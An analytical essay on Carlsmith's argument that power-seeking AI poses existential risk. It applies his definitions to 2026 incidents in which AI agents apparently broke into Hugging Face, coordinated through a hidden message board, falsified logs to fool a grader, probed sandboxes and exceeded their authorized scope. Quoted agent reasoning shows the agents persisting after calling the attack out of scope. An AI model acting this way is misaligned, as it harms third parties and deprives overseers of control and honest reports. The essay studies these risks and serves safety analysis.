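- In the weak sense, a planner makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world, in pursuit of its objectives.
- In the strong sense, it also uses whatever its model shows would work, including power, unless its objectives count against doing so.

If APS systems are planners in the strong sense, it follows almost automatically that those with faulty objectives will seek power when it would help. The uncertainty is then whether people will build strong planners at all. Carlsmith himself warns that people can confuse weaker and stronger versions of planning and strategic awareness at different points in their reasoning.

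Carlsmith's evidence for the first two premises mostly supports the weak sense. For premise 1, he cites forecasts of AI capabilities, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%, and a survey in which experts predicted when machines would outperform workers at every task. These forecasts don't cover how the machines would choose between plans. For premise 2, he relies most on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness. A factory owner might well want an AI that can plan deliveries and predict what a supplier will do, but she has no use for one that would also consider taking over the supplier's warehouse.

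Carlsmith can answer that it's hard to get one without the other. Advanced AI is useful largely because it can find solutions that people wouldn't think of, and a system that is good at this may also find solutions that people don't want. But he cautions that claims of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. People might have expected writing complex code or playing the strategy game StarCraft to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the AI systems that did these things were planning at all.

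To see whether the strong definition lowers the burden of proof or only moves it, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that planners which ignore power will be easy to build and as useful as strong planners. If they are, the argument fails. If they aren't, she accepts Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 and assigns 40% to premise 3.

| How she uses "APS" | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
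| Weak sense throughout | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Strong sense throughout | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Weak in premise 2, strong in premise 3 | 80% | 40% | 32% |

In the weak sense of "APS system", a planner that ignores power is a safe APS system, so it counts against premise 3. In the strong sense it isn't an APS system, but people who can use one have little reason to build APS systems, so it counts against premise 2. The estimate is the same in either case. It doubles only if she uses the weak sense for premise 2 and the strong sense for premise 3, because then she doesn't count the possibility under either premise.

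Carlsmith probably doesn't make this mistake, since he discusses the planner that ignores power as a reason premise 3 might be false, and his 40% presumably allows for it. But then he can't treat the link between planning and power-seeking as already established by his definitions.

### Whether humans are a counterexample

Some critics think people show that planning and power-seeking are separable. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that no law requires intelligent agents to become conquerors, and he jokes that women are an advanced intelligence without this defect. Carlsmith replies with the example of a billion-dollar check, which most people would cross the street for because it would take so little effort.

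The reply works against Pinker, but it also supports another way of separating power-seeking from planning and strategic awareness. When someone who would never try to start a billion-dollar company sees the check, her opportunities change, but her planning ability and her understanding of what money is for do not. If the same is true of AI systems, developers could have planning and strategic awareness without power-seeking as long as they kept the equivalent of the check out of the systems' reach.

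Other critics, including the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, say that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI won't have that history. The writer Maciej Cegłowski suggested something similar about culture. He remarked that AI believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be pursuing the goals that Nick Bostrom had listed as useful to almost any agent, such as surviving, getting resources and improving their own thinking.

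Carlsmith says his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on human behavior, so it doesn't matter what made humans ambitious. He finds another version of the objection more persuasive, which is that humans evolved without anyone trying to keep them from seeking power, whereas AI developers will try to prevent power-seeking in AI, and doing so might not be very hard. This is a good objection, and neither the check nor any other evidence about humans answers it.

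### When a planner would choose power

Carlsmith's later work makes it much easier to see when a system can plan without seeking power. He says the conditions that *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives for a takeover attempt apply in much the same way to milder kinds of power-seeking. He revised these conditions in 2025. Each can be absent in a system that is otherwise good at planning, and most of his examples involve people.

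| What is missing | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning that controls the behavior | A language model could make a plan, but isn't choosing its words for their consequences | A task that makes it plan |
| Sticking to the plan | Someone resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't | Better memory or supervision |
| Considering the option | The sociopath never thinks of robbing his neighbor | Someone mentions it |
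| Caring about results far enough ahead | An AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, and can't get more computing power in time | A longer task, or a faster way to get the computing power |
| Incentives that favor it overall | An employee could steal from her company but would probably get caught | Better odds |

The right-hand column extrapolates from his examples. It shows how a system that doesn't seek power now might do so after a fairly ordinary change in its situation. A system that lacks only one of these things is therefore much less reassuring than one that lacks several.

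Carlsmith spends most of his time on the incentives. He compares the best option that involves seeking power with the best one that doesn't, using four factors. "Ambition" is how much the AI values the power it would get. "Inhibition" is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, such as lying. "Failure aversion" is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and "satisfaction" is how much it likes the alternative. He doesn't write a formula, and he doesn't assume that the AI strictly maximizes anything, but the idea is roughly that it will seek power if

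*q* × (*a* − *i*) − (1 − *q*) × *f* > *s*

where *q* is its estimate of the chance of success, and the other letters stand for the four factors in the order above.

In his example, an employee considers hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she'd have to lie, steal, and then live abroad under a false name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 100, *i* = 30, *f* = 60 and *s* = 20. The left side is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than 20, so she stays honest. With a 90% chance of success, the left side would be 57, and she would steal. She would steal at any chance above about 62%. But if her inhibition were 90 instead of 30, she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed, because the left side would be 100 − 90 = 10, which is still less than 20.

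She plans equally well in all of these cases and understands what the money could do for her. In the last case she considers the theft and turns it down, so she doesn't need the kind of gap in her planning that made the grid system so hard to get right. This is a more promising way to separate planning from power-seeking, but it requires developers to give AI systems strong inhibitions, which brings back the problem of controlling their objectives.

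Carlsmith thinks the usual argument for AI takeover skips most of this calculation by assuming that the AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, then *q* is close to 1 and failure aversion doesn't matter. If there are many routes, the AI can find one it has few inhibitions about, so *i* is close to 0. The condition becomes *a* > *s*, so the AI will take over if it would like the result even slightly better than the alternative.

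Bostrom describes an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith says this plan would be much less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance of someone shutting the AI down and destroying its paperclip. If the AI was already 99.9% sure that the paperclip existed, a takeover with that risk would reduce its confidence to 99% at most.

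Carlsmith calls his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting these trade-offs, and says in the 2025 essay that he left instrumental convergence too vague. He adds, fairly, that he was already considering costs and benefits in 2021, when he wrote about what Bob would lose by stealing. He also acknowledges that Thorstad and others had made similar criticisms.

Carlsmith's 2021 inference from faulty objectives to power-seeking on some possible input still holds. The inference to power-seeking on an input the system actually receives looks weaker, since it now depends on all four factors and on the chance of success. Carlsmith expects systems to meet the planning and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default, but he calls the argument about incentives "much less clear," even for superintelligent AI.

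Carlsmith also says that by "AI agents" he will mean, by default, the dangerous kind, which satisfy the conditions about planning and motivation. They need enough awareness to consider going rogue but don't have to consider it, and he imagines them pursuing real-world goals over more than a month. His definition therefore still assumes part of what makes these agents dangerous, but he says openly what it includes and argues separately about incentives.

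### Planners that follow rules

Strong inhibitions would help little if very capable planners tended to lose them. Yudkowsky and others have argued that powerful AI systems will come to act as if they were maximizing a single consistent score, because otherwise they would waste resources. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, a trader could charge it a little for each swap until it had the fruit it started with and less money. An agent that refuses to tell one lie today, even though refusing means it will have to tell five tomorrow, can also look inconsistent.

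Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about real systems. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he distinguishes having contradictory preferences at one time from having preferences that change over time. An agent that won't lie might care on Monday about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday, so its preferences need not contradict each other at any one time. Even if changing preferences made the agent less effective, the effect might be tiny compared with other things that determine success. He suggests that a person who wants to win more should probably go to the gym or take a public speaking class before trying to make their preferences mathematically consistent.

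Carlsmith wants an AI system to follow instructions by asking whether an action obeys them and refusing the action if it doesn't, without trying to maximize how often it obeys over its lifetime. The system could still pursue long-term results when told to, but only because obeying required it. Its motives could be quite alien as long as they led to safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually received, which is very close to the 2021 standard of practical PS-alignment.

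Carlsmith takes seriously one form of the worry about consistency, that an AI's goal will sometimes conflict with the rules it has to follow. For example, an AI that has to make as much money as possible without breaking the law will make less than one that can break it. A capable system may find plans that satisfy the letter of a rule, for instance by deceiving people in ways that don't match whatever it has learned to count as lying. Carlsmith thinks this is less of a problem if the system has only a few routes to power, because developers can then hope to give it inhibitions about each one.

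The misbehavior of current AI systems is some evidence of whether they have stable objectives. Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown. He thinks they mostly did so to be helpful or harmless, to finish the task, or while playing one of several recognizable characters, though some may have developed a drive for power or survival for its own sake. He hadn't yet seen especially worrying cases in which a model did these things to pursue strange long-term goals, but he says that could change quickly.

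This is one person's reading of other people's tests, and it doesn't measure how consistently any model pursues a goal. But if he's right that models sometimes behave as different characters, inconsistency doesn't rule out practical PS-misalignment. Carlsmith's 2021 definitions allow a system to have different objectives on different occasions, so a faulty objective that lasted for one conversation could be enough. Inconsistency matters much more for premise 5, because a system that took control of a company's servers one day and stopped trying to keep it the next would be unlikely to hold power against people who wanted it back.

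### The argument without agency

The 2021 report also contains an argument that does without planning and objectives altogether. Carlsmith gives it in a footnote and thanks Christiano for discussing it with him. It predicts how a system will behave in a new situation from how it has behaved before:

1. The system's behavior promotes some outcome in a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behavior to carry over to a new circumstance.
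3. In that circumstance, seeking power would promote the outcome.
4. So we should expect the system to seek power there.

Suppose an AI has kept town A supplied with electricity through thousands of simulated storms by rerouting electricity, postponing maintenance and buying from neighboring regions. It then faces a storm in which it can keep the town supplied only by stealing computing power. If it has always found a way before, we might expect it to find this one too, whether or not anything inside it counts as a plan.

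The same history also supports the opposite prediction. If the trainers penalized the AI whenever it took something without permission, then it has always both kept town A supplied and respected other people's property. The new storm is the first time it can't do both, and we can't tell from its record which it will give up. Carlsmith acknowledges that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker if the system learned to bring about the outcome without any visible power-seeking. The argument therefore depends mostly on the inference from the AI's behavior in old circumstances to its behavior in new ones.

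*Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes arguments about AI risk in general as extrapolations from a capable AI's behavior in training to more disturbing behavior after deployment. On this view, the evidence includes every case in which a system behaved well in an unfamiliar situation. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often count surprising bad behavior as evidence that the problem is hard but don't count surprising good behavior as evidence that it's easy. He compares AI motives to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make.

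But this evidence comes from systems that mostly couldn't have gained much by misbehaving. Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting power-seeking is strongest if we assume that something like planning will develop. A planner might notice that misbehavior is much more likely to succeed in a new situation, and its good behavior when the odds were poor would then be a bad guide to how it will behave now. So even if we avoid the word "agency", we still have to ask how the system chooses what to do.

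### What would settle the question

To test whether a system can plan without seeking power, we would have to measure planning separately, on tasks where power is no help, and check that the system can predict what power would do. Otherwise, we could say that any system that doesn't seek power was never really a planner, and observing planners wouldn't settle the question. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that existing AI agents already made plans, acted on them, stuck to them and cared about results, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to tell whether they considered options for going rogue, or cared about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. A useful experiment would have to isolate these abilities.

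Suppose an AI agent has to process a large set of medical scans by a deadline and can reach some servers it has no permission to use. In half the runs, the servers would help it finish on time. In the other half, they would be useless because a slow network connection is holding up the work. If the agent takes the servers in 30 of 1,000 runs when they would help and in 28 of 1,000 when they wouldn't, it is probably just unreliable. If the figures were 30 and 1, it would be taking the servers because they helped, and its failures would look much more like the pursuit of an objective.

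The experimenters could then mention the servers to the agent, to find out whether it had overlooked the option or rejected it. They could also reduce its chance of getting caught. An agent with strong inhibitions should still not take the servers in either case, while one that had overlooked them or judged the risk too high should start taking them.

The most informative experiment would compare agents of increasing planning skill, all trained not to take things without permission, in situations unlike those in their training. If better planners took the servers more often, and only when the servers helped, that would be strong evidence for Carlsmith's hypothesis. If planning improved but agents came to take the servers no more often when the servers helped than when they didn't, and neither hints nor better odds changed this, then developers would have separated planning from power-seeking,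 at least for power-seeking on that scale.

The second result would be harder to trust. Even if an agent never took the servers in 1,000 runs, its true rate of taking them could be as high as about 0.3%, and a capable agent might behave well because it recognized the experiment. A few servers are also much less tempting than a good chance of permanent control, which no experimenter could safely offer.

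## Whether AI agents' unauthorized actions in 2026 fit the definition

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test that unintentionally resembled the experiment with the medical scans. Some of its AI agents couldn't complete their tasks as instructed and looked for a way around the instructions on other people's computers. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

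Three other cases from 2026 raise similar questions. Anthropic's models breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. If the systems involved were practically PS-misaligned, real AI systems are already receiving inputs that lead them to seek power in misaligned ways.

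### Five tests

The definitions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* give us five questions to ask about an incident:

1. Is the system an APS system?
2. Did it do something its designers didn't intend?
3. Did it do so because of a problem with its objectives, and not because it lacked skill or believed something false?
4. Was it actively trying to gain or keep power?
5. Did it do this on an input it actually received?

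Strictly, a system could be practically PS-misaligned without being an APS system. But whether the 2026 agents are APS systems matters because all of Carlsmith's premises are about APS systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other.

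For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

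Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the specified weakness. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would look through their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool this grader. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the grader worked, and on July 10 one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. By the following afternoon, most of the agents then using the message board had joined the attack.

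According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and limited private data. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's grader never checked how an agent had found the string, and they could have passed days earlier by submitting it.

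METR's findings have important limits. There was too much text for three people to read, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the analysis. METR found that Sol often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. METR also couldn't run the main model itself.

### Whether the agents were APS systems

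About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The agents clearly planned. One considered an experiment on the grader that might have helped other agents, but dropped the idea because it put the risk of sabotaging its own task at more than 10% and the chance that the experiment would matter at less than 5%. Other agents planned less well. METR found that they often had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and that they made confident predictions from very little data.

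The agents also had a fair amount of strategic awareness. They knew what stolen credentials would let them do, and one recognized that it could use a key it had found to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. They were wrong about the grader, but Carlsmith requires only reasonable accuracy, and people often misjudge how others will check their work.

Advanced capability is harder to establish. Carlsmith lists hacking among the tasks that bring power, and the agents found and combined several previously unknown security flaws within a few days. But neither METR nor OpenAI compared the agents with the best human hackers, the comparison that matters for Carlsmith. The group might qualify as one system even if no single agent did. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But nobody designed the group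 as a system, and its members sometimes blocked each other's work and ignored requests to stop.

It's reasonable to call the group a borderline APS system, at least for hacking. Carlsmith defined the category broadly, so it probably includes borderline cases.

Aschenbrenner doubted that many different AI systems would fail in the same way and work together to deceive people. These agents had different tasks and started cooperating within hours, which is some evidence against his view. But they were copies of only two models from one company, and we would expect copies to fail in similar ways.

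### A mistake or a faulty objective

OpenAI plainly didn't intend the attack. It had asked the agents to hack, but only a particular target and only through a particular weakness.

The transcripts don't support the idea that the attack on Hugging Face was a misunderstanding, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were just completing a task and may not even have considered what they were doing to be cheating. METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and found no agent that had concluded it was supposed to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

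The agents' false belief about the grader explains why their attack was pointless, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to carry it out. A bad forecast, by contrast, does explain the stock trader's loss. If the stock had risen, buying it would have been what the trader's designers wanted. But even if the grader had checked the transcripts, as the agents believed, OpenAI wouldn't have wanted them to break into another company to learn how to fool it.

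The conditions of the test also mattered. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. This is roughly the pattern that the experiment with the medical scans would test for, with agents breaking the rules mainly when following them would have meant failing. But agents that solve their tasks finish and leave, so they have less time to find a message board, which may partly explain the difference.

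Even if OpenAI's mistake in setting impossible tasks and failing to isolate the agents helped cause their actions, a faulty objective could also have contributed. An unlocked door helps explain a burglary, but so does the burglar's willingness to steal. The setup affects how often a faulty objective leads to bad behavior.

OpenAI also looked for causes in training and found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of the available tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training reinforced this behavior. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the attack.

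METR's investigators didn't study training, so this part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs produced the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. That work could take weeks or months. For now, faulty objectives are the most likely explanation, but we don't know exactly what the objectives were.

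### What the agents were after

Carlsmith's examples of misaligned power-seeking include hacking, gaining unauthorized sources of information, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. The agents did all three. It's less obvious that their goal was power, since most of them seemed to be trying to get a passing score.

METR had its analysis agents list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the grader, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 had the more general motive of getting shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

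An agent that sought power only as a means to a passing score would still fit the definition. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That is close to what instrumental convergence would lead us to expect.

More surprisingly, many of these agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, although survival is supposed to be useful to almost any agent. Most volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed the grader would fail them anyway. Carlsmith also notes that an agent can have reason to protect other agents with similar objectives, including copies of itself. An agent that gives up its own run so that hundreds of copies can pass their tests may still be seeking power for the group.

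Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part in the attack. The agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines decided not to, though it kept using its stolen credentials. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. In the terms of Carlsmith's later work, the last two agents had inhibitions about particular acts but not about the attack as a whole. METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Only between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

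There is also less evidence that the agents tried to keep power than that they tried to gain it. When their Hugging Face credentials stopped working, some reported this on the message board or waited. But OpenAI says that from July 13 to July 19, agents went back to attacking its own systems and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

### Whether the messages were inputs

The attack happened, but the agents may not have been responding to inputs in Carlsmith's sense. He sets aside cases where information reaches a system through channels its designers didn't intend, and OpenAI never intended the agents to have a message board. On a strict reading, an agent that joined the attack after reading the board was not responding to an input.

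Having read the messages would be a strange reason to excuse the agents' actions. Carlsmith wanted to exclude interference like changing a system's weights, and reading a message doesn't do that. The agents also read the messages using tools that OpenAI had given them.

The agent that started the board had only its task and the ordinary tools for working on it. After seven hours it concluded that the task was impossible and used one of those tools to ask other agents for help. So an ordinary input was enough to start the unauthorized communication, even if we don't count anything the agents later told each other.

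The incident also shows that the assumption that bad inputs are independent can be badly wrong. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few percent of them. But METR found that 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of those quickly joined in. These agents weren't a random sample, since most had found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Still, a test of the model's average behavior would have been a very poor guide to what its copies would do once they were talking to each other.

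### Mistaken targets and simulations

The other three cases leave more room for disagreement about objectives. If the models in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations thought that the three organizations they breached were part of the exercise, they made a factual mistake and were otherwise doing what Anthropic had asked. Carlsmith wouldn't call that misaligned, however much harm it did. If they realized that the organizations were real and attacked anyway, the misconfiguration only gave them the opportunity.

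What the agent believes also matters when the target is simulated. Suppose testers build a replica of a hospital's network, and an AI agent attacks it, believing it is real. Nobody is in danger, but the agent has actively tried to gain power, and Carlsmith counts failed attempts. If the agent correctly recognized the replica, the attack is much weaker evidence of how it would treat a real hospital. The attack might still be misaligned behavior if the testers had told the agent to leave the network alone, but breaking the rules of a simulation isn't necessarily an attempt to gain power over anything real.

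It can be hard to tell whether an agent believed its target was real. An agent might write that it must be in a test because it has good evidence, or because the claim makes a forbidden action look acceptable. Running the same task with clearer signs that the target is real could help tell these apart, since honest mistakes should become less common as the signs get clearer.

A count of unsanctioned actions, such as the UK institute's 19, doesn't settle whether the actions fit the definition, because an agent could take the same action out of confusion or to get something. The actions occurred in about 8% of the runs, which is a high rate if they were attempts to gain power. METR, citing the institute's incident report, mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behavior isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

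The agent on the Medicare portal got information that wasn't public, which could be a small instance of power-seeking. But it may have followed a link without realizing it wasn't supposed to. When people do this, we usually want to know whether they noticed a warning before we call it snooping.

| Case | APS system? | Unintended? | Due to objectives? | Power-seeking? | Input received? | What the verdict depends on |
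|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Borderline | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, at least for the agent that started the board | Agents wrote that the target was out of scope and carried on |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the models knew the targets were real | Yes | Whether the models took the organizations for part of the exercise |
| UK institute's runs | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | What each of the 19 actions was for |
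| Medicare portal | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Weakly, if at all | Yes | Whether the agent knew the files were off limits |

### Foreseen but unwanted

All four cases seem to pass the second test, whether the behavior was unintended, because nobody wanted it to happen, though some people at OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May 12, during training, and by May 26 one had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says an internal team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI removed the message board while repairing the damage. It then restarted the evaluations, and the agents built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that the models were breaking out of their test environments.

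Carlsmith's rule would classify another breakout by the agents as unintended even if the people who restarted the evaluations had thought it 95% likely. He admits the rule may be unprincipled, but the obvious alternatives are worse. If foreseen behavior were treated as intended, a company could make its systems count as aligned by expecting them to behave worse. He considers the word "unwanted" but thinks it covers too much, since designers also don't want their systems to play chess badly. "Catastrophic" would leave out small attempts to gain power during testing, which are some of the most useful evidence available.

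Designers may also have no intention about a particular behavior. Carlsmith asks whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact, and says there may be no answer if they never thought about asteroids. In such cases, he suggests asking whether they would have wanted the behavior. OpenAI's staff may never have considered whether an agent should tell a human about other agents' cheating, but they would presumably have wanted it to.

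The problem is easier if we separate what we can learn from an incident about the system from what we can learn about the developer. Knowing what the designers wanted helps us describe the system's objectives, while knowing what they expected helps us judge whether they were reckless. Their expectations don't matter to premise 3, which is about how hard it is to build certain systems, but they matter a great deal to whether anyone uses those systems, which is part of premise 4.

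Deliberate provocation is a harder case. Carlsmith expects developers to try to trigger power-seeking before they release a system. The testers create the bad input on purpose and would be pleased to find it, but they would still prefer the system to behave well. The behavior is therefore unintended, and the system is practically PS-misaligned because of what it did in the test. A careless developer could build an identical system, test it less, and release it without finding the input. If no user found the input either, that system would count as practically PS-aligned, even though it is no better than the careful developer's.

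### Tests that spill into the world

Carlsmith says it is better, other things being equal, for a system to seek power before deployment than after, because developers generally have more control during testing. The Hugging Face incident fits this reasoning poorly, because OpenAI says it ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products, to find out what the models could do. The filters that normally block dangerous hacking were off, and METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

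Carlsmith also describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of testing and gains real-world power although nobody chose to release it. The research model is a fairly clear case, because OpenAI never planned to release it, but it influenced the world outside OpenAI for several days. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted it, which would have been much harder if the agents had copied it elsewhere.

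Carlsmith's six premises leave this route out, and he allowed only a percentage point or two for all such omissions. At least three of the four cases happened during evaluations. This suggests that evaluations are a more important source of risk than the six premises imply, though developers may notice more of what goes wrong in evaluations because they watch them closely.

### What the cases show about premises 3 and 4

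GPT-5.6 Sol was already in public use when copies of it joined the attack. This is some evidence for one part of premise 3, that people can build unsafe systems that still look attractive. OpenAI says it had invested significantly in finding and fixing the kind of cheating that led to the attack, so a developer with a lot of money and a reason to prevent this behavior failed to prevent it.

But the incident gives less evidence about whether a safe version would have been much harder to build. OpenAI identifies the lack of a safe way out of impossible tasks as one of the main causes. If letting agents report that a task is impossible, isolating them properly and leaving the filters on would have prevented the attack, practical PS-alignment might have taken little extra work in this case.

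Premise 3 is also about the inputs a system would receive once deployed, and few customers would run thousands of copies of a model for days on impossible hacking tasks with the filters off. To use the incident as evidence for premise 3, someone has to argue that ordinary use will include inputs with the same effect. That is plausible, since customers do ask for impossible things and increasingly use many agents at once.

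If one trivial attempt to gain power is enough to make a system misaligned, the incident adds little to the case for premise 3. It adds more if Carlsmith had serious attempts in mind, because hundreds of agents kept up an attack that many of them had recognized as forbidden. That is much more serious than an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet.

None of the four cases comes close to the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. If an incident like the one at Hugging Face did, very roughly, $100 million of damage, it would take 10,000 of them to reach that threshold. Many small incidents could in principle add up to that much, but people would have many chances to respond along the way.

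The agents' aims also limited the damage. They were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything or to keep control of Hugging Face's servers after it ended. An agent with a goal that would take years to achieve might have used the same access very differently.

### Early warnings

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the three investigators used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it "might be the last one we get".

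Carlsmith also discusses warning shots, meaning misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in fairly weak systems. He expected them if practical PS-alignment was a real problem, and wrote that they should make us very worried. He thought it would be better for them to come early, when systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to respond.

He had two reasons to doubt that warnings would be enough even if people took them seriously. First, a fix may remove only the symptom. If developers penalize a system whenever they catch it lying, it might learn to tell only the lies they won't catch. Second, more capable systems should be better at predicting what people will notice, so they will make fewer obvious attempts that fail. Warnings could then become rarer although nobody had solved the problem, and people might conclude that the earlier systems had misbehaved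 because they weren't intelligent enough.

In a footnote, Carlsmith considers the possibility that there would be almost no warnings, because a system that understands how useful power is may also understand what will happen if it gets caught. The Hugging Face agents count against this. They understood what stolen credentials were good for, but METR found that they rarely thought about hiding from people. They wrote openly about cheating in reasoning that investigators later read. So there seems to be a stage at which AI systems can seek power quite skillfully and still leave plain evidence of it.

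How long this stage will last is much less clear. At least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the ones METR found were small tests. The agents did this to fool the grader, which they thought would decide their score. If future agents come to believe that human reviewers decide it, they might try as hard to fool them.

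So far, the warning signs have become more dramatic as the systems have improved. OpenAI says that its models' ways of cheating have grown more complex, though it describes most of the cheating as simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. Carlsmith's prediction is about systems that can reliably judge whether they will get caught, so this trend doesn't refute it, but it does mean that a sudden drop in incidents would be hard to interpret. If the next models stop leaving each other messages, developers will need a way to tell whether the models no longer try to cheat or just hide it better.

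The agents hadn't hidden their messages well enough to keep OpenAI's staff from finding them, so no one had to see through a deception in May and June. The staff who found the messages in late May apparently didn't convey their significance to the people who handled the July outage, and those people approved a new round of tests.

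## Why anyone would deploy a system that seeks power

Premise 4 requires people to deploy practically PS-misaligned systems, and those systems to do a trillion dollars of damage. Deploying them is a more deliberate choice than the one OpenAI staff made in July, when they approved another round of tests rather than a release, and apparently didn't know what the agents had been doing. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues roughly that people would deploy such systems because they will be very useful, and that the people releasing them will either misjudge what they will do or decide to take the chance.

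### Why people would build such systems at all

Premise 2 says that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems, in the broad sense that people have an incentive to make flammable tables when flammable wood is cheap. So there could be strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and understand power even if customers only wanted their invoices processed. Carlsmith takes it for granted that people will want to automate research, engineering and business strategy. He has to show that automating them will produce planners with strategic awareness, and he gives three reasons to expect this.

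Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning is a good way to get a particular result in a complicated, unfamiliar environment with little room for trial and error, and many valuable tasks are like this, such as launching a product or running an experiment. To do them well, a system also has to understand its situation, including what people want and who could get in its way. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

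The available techniques might also favor APS systems. The cheapest way to automate a thousand different tasks may be to train one general agent that learns quickly, then adapt it to each task. And developers who train a model on huge amounts of internet text can't easily stop it from learning how power works. This case is most like the flammable tables, since a company that wanted help with its invoices might find that every affordable system had also learned how people gain power.

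Finally, planning and strategic awareness might be unintended by-products. A system trained hard enough to predict text might start to plan internally because planning improves its predictions. It might also infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who provided it.

Splitting a task among several simpler systems might not avoid the problem. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the work of its chief executive. One system predicts earnings, another generates plans to raise them, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and another breaks the plan into smaller tasks. None of these systems is trying to make the company money, but together they plan toward that goal. People could provide a useful check by doing some of the steps themselves, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them because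 they would slow everything down.

Carlsmith still leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and much harder tasks may not either. Specialized systems could do most of the work, like factory workers who each have one job. Developers might also avoid APS systems because of the danger, or because such systems might have moral claims on us. He says he would find it substantially comforting if APS systems weren't uniquely useful for some of the tasks we want AI to do.

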